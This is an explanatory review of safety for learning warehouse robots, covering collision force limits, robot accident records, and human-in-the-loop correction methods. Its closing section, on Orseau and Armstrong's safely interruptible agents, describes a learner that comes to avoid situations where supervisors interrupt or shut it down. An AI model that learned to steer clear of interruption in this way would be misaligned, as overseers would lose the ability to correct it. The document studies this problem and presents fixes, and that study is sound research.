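The 140-newton limit applies to slow, sustained contact. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. The faster blow far exceeds even 280 newtons. These limits mark where pain begins, not injury. Zanella and colleagues trace them largely to a study at the University of Mainz, which measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain in 29 places on the body. A force of 300 newtons on the chest may therefore hurt without injuring anyone. But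 a force within the limit may injure someone if a box corner or a tool concentrates it on a small area, so the specification also limits pressure.

### Heavy vehicles, trapped people and falling humanoids

The model is less useful for vehicles because it covers only the first blow and leaves out what happens next. If a vehicle weighs much more than the person, the reduced mass is close to the mass of the body part, so in that first blow a one-tonne vehicle and a ten-tonne vehicle hit a person's chest with almost the same peak force.

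A one-tonne vehicle moving at 1 metre a second has 500 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits a person, only about 19 joules go into compressing their chest before the force peaks. The vehicle keeps most of the rest and can still knock the person down, run over their feet or carry them into a rack.

The force is also far greater if the person cannot move backwards. In the model, someone with a rack behind them has infinite mass, so μ equals the robot's whole effective mass. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not explicitly cover this case and recommend calculating it separately. The table gives the peak forces for the arm described above and for a one-tonne vehicle.

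| Contact | Peak force at 0.25 m/s | Peak force at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, chest free to move | 131 N | 522 N |
| Arm, chest against a rack | 153 N | 612 N |
| One-tonne vehicle, chest free to move | 245 N | 981 N |
| One-tonne vehicle, chest against a rack | 1,250 N | 5,000 N |
| One-tonne vehicle, lower leg of a standing person | 512 N | 2,046 N |

The rack adds less than a fifth to the force from the light arm but multiplies the force from the vehicle by five. The same steering error at the same speed may therefore bruise a picker in an open area but crush one working against the shelves. The 5,000-newton figure is too simple to take literally, because the spring would have to compress by 20 centimetres, roughly the depth of a chest, but it does indicate a severe crushing injury.

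A low vehicle is more likely to hit a leg, and the specification is stricter for legs. The limit for the lower leg is 130 newtons, and the effective mass is that of the whole body because a standing person can't pull the leg away. Even at 0.25 metres a second, the vehicle in the table hits with almost twice the force allowed for brief contact.

The model also leaves out any outside force during the collision, including the push of the motor, but a vehicle that has not detected the contact keeps driving. If the wheels can push with a fifth of the vehicle's weight, it presses a trapped person with nearly 2,000 newtons, however slowly it was moving at contact. A low speed limit then gives little protection unless something also stops the motor.

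Another reason the model fits a falling humanoid poorly is that it counts only half the moving mass. That suits an arm on a fixed base, where the base carries much of the weight, but a humanoid can land on someone with most of its mass. Gravity also speeds it up as it falls, so limiting how fast the robot walks or moves its arms does not limit the speed of the impact. A 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release about 620 joules in a fall, compared with 7.5 joules for the arm in the example moving at 1 metre a second. If the humanoid topples stiffly, like a pole 1.7 metres tall, its head is moving at about 7 metres a second when it hits the floor. Cutting the power may cause the fall, because a humanoid needs its motors to balance.

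### What accident records can show

Calculations like these estimate how severe a collision would be. Researchers have also used accident records to find out how robots have hurt people, although most of the recorded accidents involved machines that were not learning.

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 robot-related deaths by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then reading the description of each case. Stationary robots were involved in 34 deaths and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

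*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined severe, non-fatal injuries using reports that US employers file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Employers have to report any injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. The study identified 77 accidents involving robots between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The injuries from mobile robots are the better guide to how the box collector might hurt someone.

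Robots account for a very small share of severe injuries. OSHA received 9,034 severe-injury reports in 2024, while the study found about ten robot accidents a year. However, federal OSHA covers only about half of US workers, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). Researchers can also miss an accident if the employer's description does not make clear that the machine was a robot.

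The largest set of cases comes from Ohio, where Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state's insurance claims for work injuries. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases, and 1,076 were confirmed as robot-related. Fixed robots accounted for 87.1 per cent of these and mobile robots for 5.9 per cent. About 85 per cent of the claims were for injuries that kept the worker off work for a week or less. Annual claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades, and the researchers suggest that better safety standards may have contributed.

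Only four of the claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities, but this is weak evidence that warehouse robots are safe. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so they are not in the data, and they may include some of the biggest users of warehouse robots. Suresh and colleagues also did not have reliable employee numbers for every employer, so they could not calculate injury rates or tell whether the low count reflected a low risk or very few people working near robots.

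These records cannot show whether learning robots are more or less dangerous than conventional ones. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which usually repeat a fixed program. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* gives the date, the industry and a one-line description of each accident, but not how the machine's software chose its movements. While few people work beside learning robots, even an absence of accidents would be weak evidence that they are safe.

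The records show more about how injuries happen. A vehicle can pin someone against a rack whether an engineer wrote its route or a neural network chose it. People will also keep approaching stopped robots to clear jams, and a robot whose policy has changed may restart in a way they do not expect.

### Do robotic warehouses injure fewer people?

Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared robotic and conventional Amazon fulfilment centres, using data from more than 140 sites in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries, which the researchers defined as those that caused workers to miss work. They had 77 per cent more non-severe injuries, such as strains that often led to lighter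 duties.

George Mason University attributes the fall in severe injuries to machines doing the heavy lifting and long walks. The rise in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which fits workers' reports of faster, more repetitive work. A robot can therefore contribute to an injury without touching anyone.

OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* quotes a less favourable finding from a coalition of labour unions, that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54 per cent more than non-robotic sites. The findings may differ partly because they define serious injuries differently. Suppose a conventional site has two severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers. Applying the changes that Burtch and colleagues found gives a robotic site 1.2 severe and 5.3 non-severe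 injuries. Severe injuries, meaning those that cause missed work, have fallen by 40 per cent, but a count that also treats light-duty cases as serious has risen from 5 to 6.5. The sites may also differ in age, size and the goods they handle, and a simple comparison for one year does not separate those differences from the effect of the robots.

The fall in severe injuries is good evidence that automation can make warehouse work less dangerous, but it does not directly support putting learning robots in open aisles. Much of the benefit came from robots that brought goods to workers and spared them the walk. A robot that learns among pickers could spare them the same walk, but it would also expose them to its mistakes.

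### Accidents after a stop, a handover or a software change

Some of the most relevant accidents happened while a person was helping a machine, switching its mode, or changing its software. A learning robot with a human supervisor would often go through such changes.

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old warehouse worker in Washington State. According to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets and stuck to the forks. Strips that entered the vehicle's detection field registered as obstacles and frequently set off alarms. The worker was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area the sensor covered, to reach a strip. FACE, a programme that investigates deaths at work, found that the vehicle was not in emergency-stop mode. Once the worker removed the strip, the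 system reset and the forks came down on him.

The sensor had worked as designed, but it was checking for obstacles in the wrong place to protect him. Pausing a learning robot can create the same danger if the policy resumes as soon as the obstacle disappears. A person who approaches the robot needs it to stay stopped until someone deliberately restarts it.

Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases* describes a second accident, in a cold store where trucks ran automatically within the aisles but needed drivers to get them there. In December 2020, a truck was changing from manual to automatic operation when it struck a rack upright at 5 miles an hour, or about 2.2 metres a second. The rack collapsed, and much of the 1.5 million pounds of stock came down, crushing a worker 200 feet away. A robot that learns to keep its distance from people could still cause such an accident, because nobody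 needs to be near the truck when it hits the rack.

The third case involved a software change. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a register of robot accidents, draws only on OSHA's accident summary. On 24 May 2019, an employee was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, in an area the vehicle's software had previously excluded. Someone changed the program to mark that area as "free", and the vehicle placed a pallet of tile there, pinning her against another pallet. A co-worker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The employee went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

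This vehicle was following a changed program, not learning. It is unclear from the summary why the emergency stop failed or whether anyone had told the employee about the change.

A learning robot could enter a new area without anyone editing a map. Suppose the box collector has never used the gap behind the packing table because its early policy gave the route a low value. After an update, the route's estimated value rises and the robot begins to drive through the gap, where a packer has been stacking empty boxes for months. Engineers who compare the old and new policies by their delivery rates would see only an improvement. They could keep the robot out of the gap by enforcing an excluded zone with software outside the policy, so that learning can't open it. The zone would still need protection from manual changes like the one that opened an excluded zone in 2019.

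## What does a robot learn when a person takes the controls?

A takeover corrects one mistake, and developers also want it to reduce the need for later takeovers. When a supervisor steers the box-collecting robot around a kneeling picker, the computer can record what the sensors showed, what the policy was about to do and what the supervisor did instead. Learning methods differ in which of these records they keep and how they use them. Some train the policy to copy the supervisor's actions, while others use those actions as evidence about which actions lead to reward.

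### Collecting corrections where the robot goes wrong

A robot that copies recordings of a skilled driver has no examples to follow once an error takes it somewhere the driver never went. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer records each state together with the expert's action.
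2. The algorithm trains a policy to copy those actions.
3. The policy performs the task, and the expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches.
4. The algorithm adds the new records to all the old ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 3.

Suppose the box collector drifts to within 20 centimetres of a shelf under its first policy. The expert labels the camera images from that position "steer right", so the next policy learns from examples of how to get back to the middle of the aisle.

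This changes how errors add up. For plain copying, the extra cost could grow with T², the square of the number of steps. For a policy that has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove a different bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, not in those the expert visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. Suppose again that the robot takes 100 actions and ε is 0.001. If the expert can always undo an error within five steps, u is 5 and the extra cost is at most 0.5 steps off course, compared with 10 under the earlier bound. If the expert cannot undo an error, u can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 10. The method helps most with errors that a driver can correct, such as drifting, and least with those a driver cannot, such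 as knocking someone down.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A policy trained only on the expert's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because the program had never been stuck there itself. DAgger's policies also got stuck, but they then received examples of how to get free.

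The expert could label the states that led to a fall only after the kart had fallen during training, and the game then put the kart back on the track. A warehouse robot that collected examples this way would have to come close to shelves and people while an unfinished policy controlled it.

### Letting the supervisor decide when to take over

DAgger is also awkward for a human expert. In its simplest form, the human gives steering commands that have no effect on the vehicle, because the policy is driving. In another form, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the vehicle follows the human or the policy. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer badly under either arrangement. Drivers rely on feeling the vehicle respond, and when control switches back and forth, the vehicle seems to lag behind their commands. They may then overcorrect, which gives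 the policy poor examples and can make the vehicle unstable.

In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The human then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. The algorithm adds only these recovery actions to the training data. In the box collector's case, a ten-second recovery at two actions a second would add 20 examples, all from a situation the policy had handled badly.

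Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 metres. Each method began with a policy trained on 10,000 recorded human actions, then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The road test used a real car with a safety driver aboard, but the parked cars were simulated. Over 5,000 samples, or about a kilometre of driving, the policy that only copied recordings had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues say this is too little data for firm conclusions. Even a policy that averaged one collision per kilometre would have more than a one-in-three chance of driving a given kilometre without a collision.

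The takeovers also provided a way to estimate risk. The policy consisted of several neural networks trained on the same data, and the spread of their outputs measured doubt. The computer recorded the doubt at each takeover, and the average of the last quarter of these records became a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold and about 7.5 in states above it. A threshold like this could later trigger takeovers automatically, although Kelly and colleagues used it only to assess the policy.

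During training, safety depended entirely on the human. Kelly and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable where the human cannot quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation. A blind corner in a warehouse may be such a place.

### Hu-bot: a joystick and seven boxes

The Hu-bot experiment studied takeovers in a task closer to warehouse work. Miras and colleagues had a small wheeled robot search for seven green boxes in a walled arena two metres square. The robot had eight infrared distance sensors and a smartphone camera. To find a box, it only had to come within a few millimetres, and the box then disappeared. Each action set the speeds of the two wheels for 0.4 seconds, and an attempt ended after 200 actions, or 80 seconds, unless the robot found every box sooner.

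The robot first learned alone, in simulation, in 21 separate runs of 35,000 actions each. It earned 100 points for reaching a box and a small reward for having green in view, and it lost 0.1 points for each action with no green in view. Miras then watched the best policy from each run. Ten runs showed no apparent problem. In some of the other 11, the robot turned on the spot needlessly. In one it only drove straight ahead, and in others it got stuck at a wall. In the three worst runs, the robot reached fewer than two boxes on average.

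Miras continued these 11 runs with a joystick that overrode the policy. Moving either of its two controls replaced the policy's commands to both wheels, and releasing them returned control to the policy at once. Each run could continue for up to 5,000 more actions, about 33 minutes of driving. To learn from the help, the algorithm needed four changes:

- The robot stopped exploring. With random movements added, Miras could not easily see whether the robot had learned a correction, and the robot often seemed stubborn.
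- While Miras was steering, the replay buffer stored the joystick action and left out the action the policy had chosen.
- A help reward of 0.1 replaced the penalty of 0.1 whenever Miras was steering with no box in view.
- The replay buffer kept only the latest 200 records, or 80 seconds of driving, so that a clumsy correction would soon disappear.

The help reward gives the robot immediate credit for actions whose benefit comes later. To free the robot from a corner, Miras might reverse for four actions and turn for another four before a box came into view. Under the original reward, the robot would have lost 0.8 points for those eight actions and learned slowly, if at all, that they were useful. With the help reward, it gained 0.8 points for them.

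However, a distant box fills very little of the image and might earn the robot only 0.03 points, less than the 0.1 it gets for being helped with nothing in view. The robot could learn to prefer situations in which it had needed help. Miras and colleagues therefore added 0.1 to every positive reward as well, whether or not anyone was steering, so the distant box would earn 0.13.

Seven of the 11 runs improved. In five of them, the robot found more boxes and finished sooner, and in the other two it only became faster. Across all 11 runs, the robot found an average of 6.5 boxes in 153 steps with help, and 5 boxes in 174 steps without. These averages compare two continuations of the same runs, one with the joystick and one without, rather than the robots before and after help, which is sensible because the robots might have improved with extra practice alone. But the unhelped robots also had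 exploration switched off and a very short buffer, which left them few ways to discover anything better. The result shows that help was better than continuing alone under those settings. Miras and colleagues accept that adjusting the algorithm or the reward might also have fixed the imperfect runs.

They then tested two finished policies on a physical robot, one that had received help and one that had not needed it. The first found 3 per cent fewer boxes than in simulation, and the second found 1 per cent fewer. However, all the joystick training had taken place in simulation.

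The experiment has serious limits as evidence about safety. Miras was the only helper and had developed the system, so a warehouse worker might do worse. Help began only after learning had levelled off, which left out the early period when a policy is at its worst. No people were in the arena. Miras and colleagues say that the problems they corrected were not necessarily hazardous but illustrate how a robot could become hazardous. The experiment measured competence and relates to safety by analogy. If a person with a joystick can stop a robot from spinning uselessly, they might also be able to stop one from driving at someone.

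One of the helped runs shows why that analogy may fail. Before the help, the robot rotated uselessly. Afterwards, it bumped quickly and lightly against the wall, and Miras still rated its behaviour as good. That rating may be reasonable in an empty arena, but in a warehouse the robot might bump into someone's leg.

### Using corrections in reinforcement learning

HG-DAgger's policy copies its supervisor, including the supervisor's hesitations and mistakes. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which the robot uses corrections, along with its other experience, to estimate how much reward an action leads to. If the robot later finds a better action, it can use that instead.

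Training starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations in one replay buffer, while a second buffer collects the robot's own experience. As in *BEE*, corrections go into both buffers, and each training batch takes half its records from each. If the first buffer holds 2,000 records and the second 18,000, a record in the first is nine times as likely to be drawn as one in the second. A correction is in both, so it is ten times as likely to be drawn as a step the policy took alone. Corrections therefore keep their influence on training even when they make up a small part of the robot's experience.

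This is almost the opposite of Hu-bot, where a correction disappeared after 80 seconds of driving. A short memory limits the damage from a bad correction, but it also loses good ones. For rare dangers, the longer memory seems better, because a robot that no longer encounters a danger can forget how to avoid it.

Operators took over often at first, sometimes for long stretches, and then less often and more briefly as the policy improved. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that robots learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. They also warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because these make the algorithm overestimate the value of states. If an operator always drives a lost box-collecting robot to the packing table, the robot can start to treat being lost as a good way to earn a reward.

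For tasks with contact, the system also limited how hard the arm could push while it explored. The controller acts like a spring between the arm and its target position, and it limits how far ahead the target can be. If the spring had a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and the limit were one centimetre, the arm would press with a steady force of at most 20 newtons, whatever target the policy set. The limit works even if the operator doesn't notice a problem. It does not limit the force of the first impact from a fast arm, which depends on the arm's speed and mass. Tasks that needed fast movements, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, used a different controller that commanded forces directly.

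The robots learned tasks such as inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6 hours. Afterwards, the reinforcement learning policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task. Imitation policies, which for most tasks were trained by HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a comparable number of takeovers, had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent. The reinforcement learning policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task rather than 9.6, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one.

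Corrections were essential for some tasks but not for others. For comparison, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained the robot without corrections but with ten times the usual number of demonstrations. It inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of attempts and never succeeded in fitting a car dashboard, but it still flipped an object in a pan every time.

### Does the perfect score hold up elsewhere?

HIL-SERL did much worse when another group tested it. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with the public versions of HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, which the group adapted to its robot arm. The table gives each finished policy's success rate, in percent, over 60 test attempts.

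| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7 | 1.7 | 100 |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3 | 6.7 | 95 |
| Inserting a plug | 5 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Routing two cables | 5 | 0 | 95 |

HIL-SERL had roughly twice the success rate of imitation in its developers' tests, but here it came last on every task. Training time may explain part of the reversal. ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and if the other methods trained for about as long, HIL-SERL had less time than in most of its developers' experiments. The tasks and robots also differed, and researchers usually know how to get the best from their own method. A company could not assume that its robots would reach 100 per cent because the original ones did. It should be equally cautious about ReF-HIL's figures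 until another group has tested the method.

ReF-HIL is designed to learn more from each takeover. A separate network learns from successful human experience how valuable a good action is in each state, and the algorithm corrects the robot's own estimate if it is lower. The algorithm also lowers the relative value of up to ten actions that the policy took in the second before a takeover, on the assumption that something went wrong then. Another network learns which actions are close to those that people chose. The policy can look for better actions within that region without any penalty for differing from the human, but each update pushes it back if it goes outside.

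The robot's freedom inside the region matters. On the cable task, Luo, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from a reference action learned from the human data. After about 70 minutes, the policy with the penalty succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and the one without it in 90 per cent, although they trained each version only once. People's corrections seem to be a good guide to where the robot should search, but it can probably perform better if it isn't held closely to them.

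The operator can also mark a state as unrecoverable. The algorithm then gives that state the value of never finishing the task, which reflects only wasted steps. So if an operator used the same mark for a jammed plug and an injured hand, the robot would learn to avoid both equally.

### Learning without a reward on mobile robots

The methods above for robot arms still need a way to tell when the robot has succeeded. Peng and colleagues trained a legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without such a signal. The robots learned only from when a person took over and what that person did. A reward for safe movement among people is hard to write, so learning without one is attractive for a warehouse.

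At each step of a takeover, the system records both the human's action and the one the policy would have taken. The algorithm trains a value estimate towards +1 for the human's action and −1 for the policy's. If the box collector's policy chooses "forward" towards a kneeling picker and the supervisor chooses "left", the value of "left" in that state moves towards +1 and that of "forward" towards −1.

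These values spread to other states through the same kind of update as in Q-learning, but with a reward of zero. With a discount factor of 0.95, if the best action in a state has a value of 1, the value of an action leading to that state moves towards 0.95, and the value of the action before it moves towards about 0.90. The algorithm therefore assigns values to actions nobody corrected. The policy learns to choose actions with high values, while a second term in its training keeps it close to what the human did.

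The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide using only colour and depth images. Training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervised driving, and each session finished within 15 minutes. People walked in the corridor during training, and some crossed directly in front of the robot, which is the closest any experiment described here comes to a picker stepping out from behind a pallet.

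Peng and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each skill and compared the results with those of a policy that copied a similar amount of recorded human driving. The robot succeeded in 18 trials when a person walked around it, compared with 9 for the copying policy. When a person suddenly appeared in front of it, the robot stopped and later resumed correctly in all 20 trials, compared with 12 for the copying policy. It passed fixed obstacles in 17 trials, compared with 10.

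A trial counted as a failure if the robot hit anything, which makes these results more relevant to safety than most success rates. But a trial also failed if the robot got stuck, so the two failures around a walking person may not have been collisions. Twenty trials is also a small sample. A robot that failed to stop for one person in ten would still pass all 20 about 12 per cent of the time.

In a separate task, the robots had to follow a person and failed if they came within one metre, fell more than five metres behind or lost track of the person. The legged robot succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns, which nobody had shown it in training. The delivery robot succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on how the person moved.

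### Learning while the robot does its job

Training can continue after the robot starts useful work. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) introduces Sirius, a system in which a person watches a working robot arm and takes over when it is about to fail. These takeovers produce data for the next version of the policy, which trains while the robot keeps working with a fixed one. The tasks included fitting gears and packing coffee pods.

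Sirius trains a robot to copy actions, as HG-DAgger does, but the robot also learns from its own successful work. Sirius sorts the records into four groups and gives each group a weight. Suppose 1,000 records consist of 100 from the original demonstrations, 100 from takeovers, 50 from just before takeovers and 750 from the rest of the robot's work. Sirius sets the takeovers' share of the training to 50 per cent, so each takeover record has a weight of 5, meaning it counts five times as much as it would without weighting. The demonstrations keep their original share of 10 per cent. The records from just before takeovers get a weight of zero, and the robot's other actions supply the remaining 40 per cent, so each has a weight of about 0.53.

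The system discards the 15 actions before each takeover because its operator took about two seconds on average to react to a mistake. Otherwise, the policy would learn to repeat the mistakes that led to the takeovers. The operator could still rescue a gear after two seconds, but a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel three metres in that time.

After three rounds of work and retraining, the policy's success rate without help was higher than that of the best earlier methods, by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real robots. With the operator's help, the robots completed every task. The share of work that needed the operator also fell from round to round.

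Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues also studied which records to delete when storage is limited. In simulation, they kept only 500 attempts at each of two tasks, out of more than 3,000 for one and 1,600 for the other. Deleting the attempts with the fewest takeovers first worked at least as well as keeping everything, while the other rules they tried worked less well. Attempts with takeovers show the robot what to do in trouble, and uneventful ones add little new information. For a warehouse robot, the same rule would help preserve records of encounters with people that an ordinary replay buffer would eventually delete.

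The approach is labour-intensive because a single operator had to supervise each task constantly, even when the robot needed little help. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues measured workload in Sirius as the share of time the operator spent steering, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the mental effort of watching.

### Correcting pretrained models

A robot that starts from a vision-language-action model can learn from fewer takeovers, because the model can already do much of the task.

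*BEE* trains a small policy to adjust such a model's movements, and accounts for the fact that people's corrections are more consistent in some respects than in others. A correction model predicts how a person would adjust a proposed movement, and how much that adjustment varies in each dimension. Suppose people who correct the box collector steer to about 10 degrees left, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and choose speeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres a second. An action that differs from the expected correction by 3 degrees and 0.2 metres a second is three standard deviations away in steering and one in speed. The algorithm averages the squares of these, which gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5. If that exceeds a set limit, training pushes the policy back towards the expected correction, mainly in steering, leaving the policy freer to find a better speed.

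Across three real tasks and one simulated task, *BEE* succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts on average, while two competing methods given the same amount of robot data succeeded in 57.5 and 42.1 per cent. The first of those methods also used human corrections, and its average intervention rate was 49.0 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent for *BEE*. However, consistency is a less reliable guide to safety than to skill. Supervisors may swerve left around one picker and right around another, and this variation would loosen the constraint on steering when a wrong choice could hurt someone.

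*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) also trains a small policy that adds adjustments to a large model's actions. The paper reports an average success rate above 95 per cent after 1.5 hours of training on real robots. A scale factor between 0 and 1 limits the size of the adjustments, which keeps the small policy's exploration close to the large model's original behaviour.

The operator's correction is also added to the model's action, and the published formula scales it in the same way. Suppose a vehicle used this scheme with a factor of 0.3. If the model commanded 1 metre a second forward and the operator pulled the control fully back to request 1 metre a second in reverse, the vehicle would still move forward at 0.7 metres a second. An operator who expected to take over fully could be badly surprised. The system therefore needs its separate emergency reset, which lets the operator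 end an attempt that a correction can't save. The reset also marks the attempt as a failure, so the robot has no success to learn from.

### Which studies measured collisions?

All these methods can reduce the need for help, but few of the experiments measured anything close to injury. The table lists what each experiment measured for its main results.

| Study | Main results |
|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Falls from a track and distance travelled, in video games |
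| Kelly and colleagues | Collisions with simulated cars and departures from the road |
| Miras and colleagues | Boxes found and steps taken |
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | Task success, time per task and share of steps under human control |
| Peng and colleagues | Success on real robots, with any collision a failure in the corridor; crash rate in simulation |
| Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues | Task success and share of human control |
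| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Task success, length of attempts and share of human control |
| *BEE* | Task success and intervention rate |
| Liu, Mai and colleagues | Task success |

Only Kelly and colleagues and Peng and colleagues counted collisions or treated them as failures in tests on real vehicles, and only Peng and colleagues did so with people in the robot's path. In both cases, nobody took over from the robot during these tests. The results show that a robot can learn from a supervisor to avoid collisions later, but they don't measure how many collisions the supervisor prevented while it was learning.

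To find out whether a supervisor reduces contacts and near misses during training, researchers would need to count them with and without a supervisor, using padded dummies in a closed cell. Companies could also identify the takeovers that protected people if they logged the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person at each takeover. For example, if a robot was two metres from a worker and moving towards them at 1.5 metres a second when a person took over, it would have reached the worker in about 1.3 seconds.

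## Can being interrupted teach the robot the wrong lesson?

Developers want a robot to learn from its supervisor's corrections, but it can also learn from the interruption itself. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) illustrate the danger in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, earning a reward of 0.6 for each, or go outside and bring in a box, earning 1. Bringing boxes in earns more because that job matters more. However, it rains on half the trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing on those trips.

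With these interruptions, a trip outside earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay in. The same would happen whenever people interrupted more than 40 per cent of its trips. These rewards are per job. In Orseau and Armstrong's diagram, a trip takes two steps, so it would earn only 0.5 per step even in dry weather.

The robot has estimated its rewards correctly, but it has treated the supervisor's actions as part of the job. If the company later puts a roof over the yard, the designers will want the robot to go outside again. A robot that now rarely explores may take a long time to discover that nobody interrupts it there any more.

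### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

A robot is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change what it ends up learning about the task. Its policy should approach the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, so it should learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

To put this in symbols, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. While the interruption lasts, the robot follows an interruption policy π_INT, such as "stop" or "back away". Its behaviour in state s is then a mixture:

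INT(π)(a|s) = θₜ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θₜ·I(s))·π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learned policy picks action a. I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a button, and θₜ is the probability that the robot then obeys. The learned policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some sequence θₜ rising towards 1 for which

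V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

The history hₜ is everything that has happened to the interrupted robot up to time t. V* is the return it would collect from then on under the best policy, and V^π is the return under its own learned policy, both without further interruptions. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap between the two returns shrinks to zero.

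### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa does not

Q-learning has this property because it is off-policy. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the discounted estimate of the best action in the next state. The action that the robot actually carries out next does not enter the formula. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is on-policy and does use that action:

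r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action carried out next.

Suppose the warehouse robot has gone outside, where its estimated values are 1 for "carry a box" and 0 for "shut down". We can ignore discounting for a single trip. On a dry trip, both algorithms move the estimate for "go outside" towards 1. On a wet trip, the supervisor shuts the robot down. Q-learning still uses the value of the best available action, "carry a box", and moves the estimate towards 1, while Sarsa uses the value of "shut down" and moves it towards 0. Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.5, so the robot stays inside and sorts boxes.

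Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state task with a discount factor of 0.5 to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. The robot can stay in the first state and earn a reward of 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can instead earn 1 by moving to the second state, where it can earn another 1 unless a supervisor forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75, so Sarsa settles on staying. The interruptions then stop because the robot never goes where they happen. The falling intervention rate would look like progress, although the robot has permanently given up the better plan.

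Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. Their version, Safe Sarsa, draws a′ from the robot's own policy even when a supervisor has imposed a different action. In the example, that policy would nearly always choose "carry a box", so the estimate for "go outside" approaches 1.

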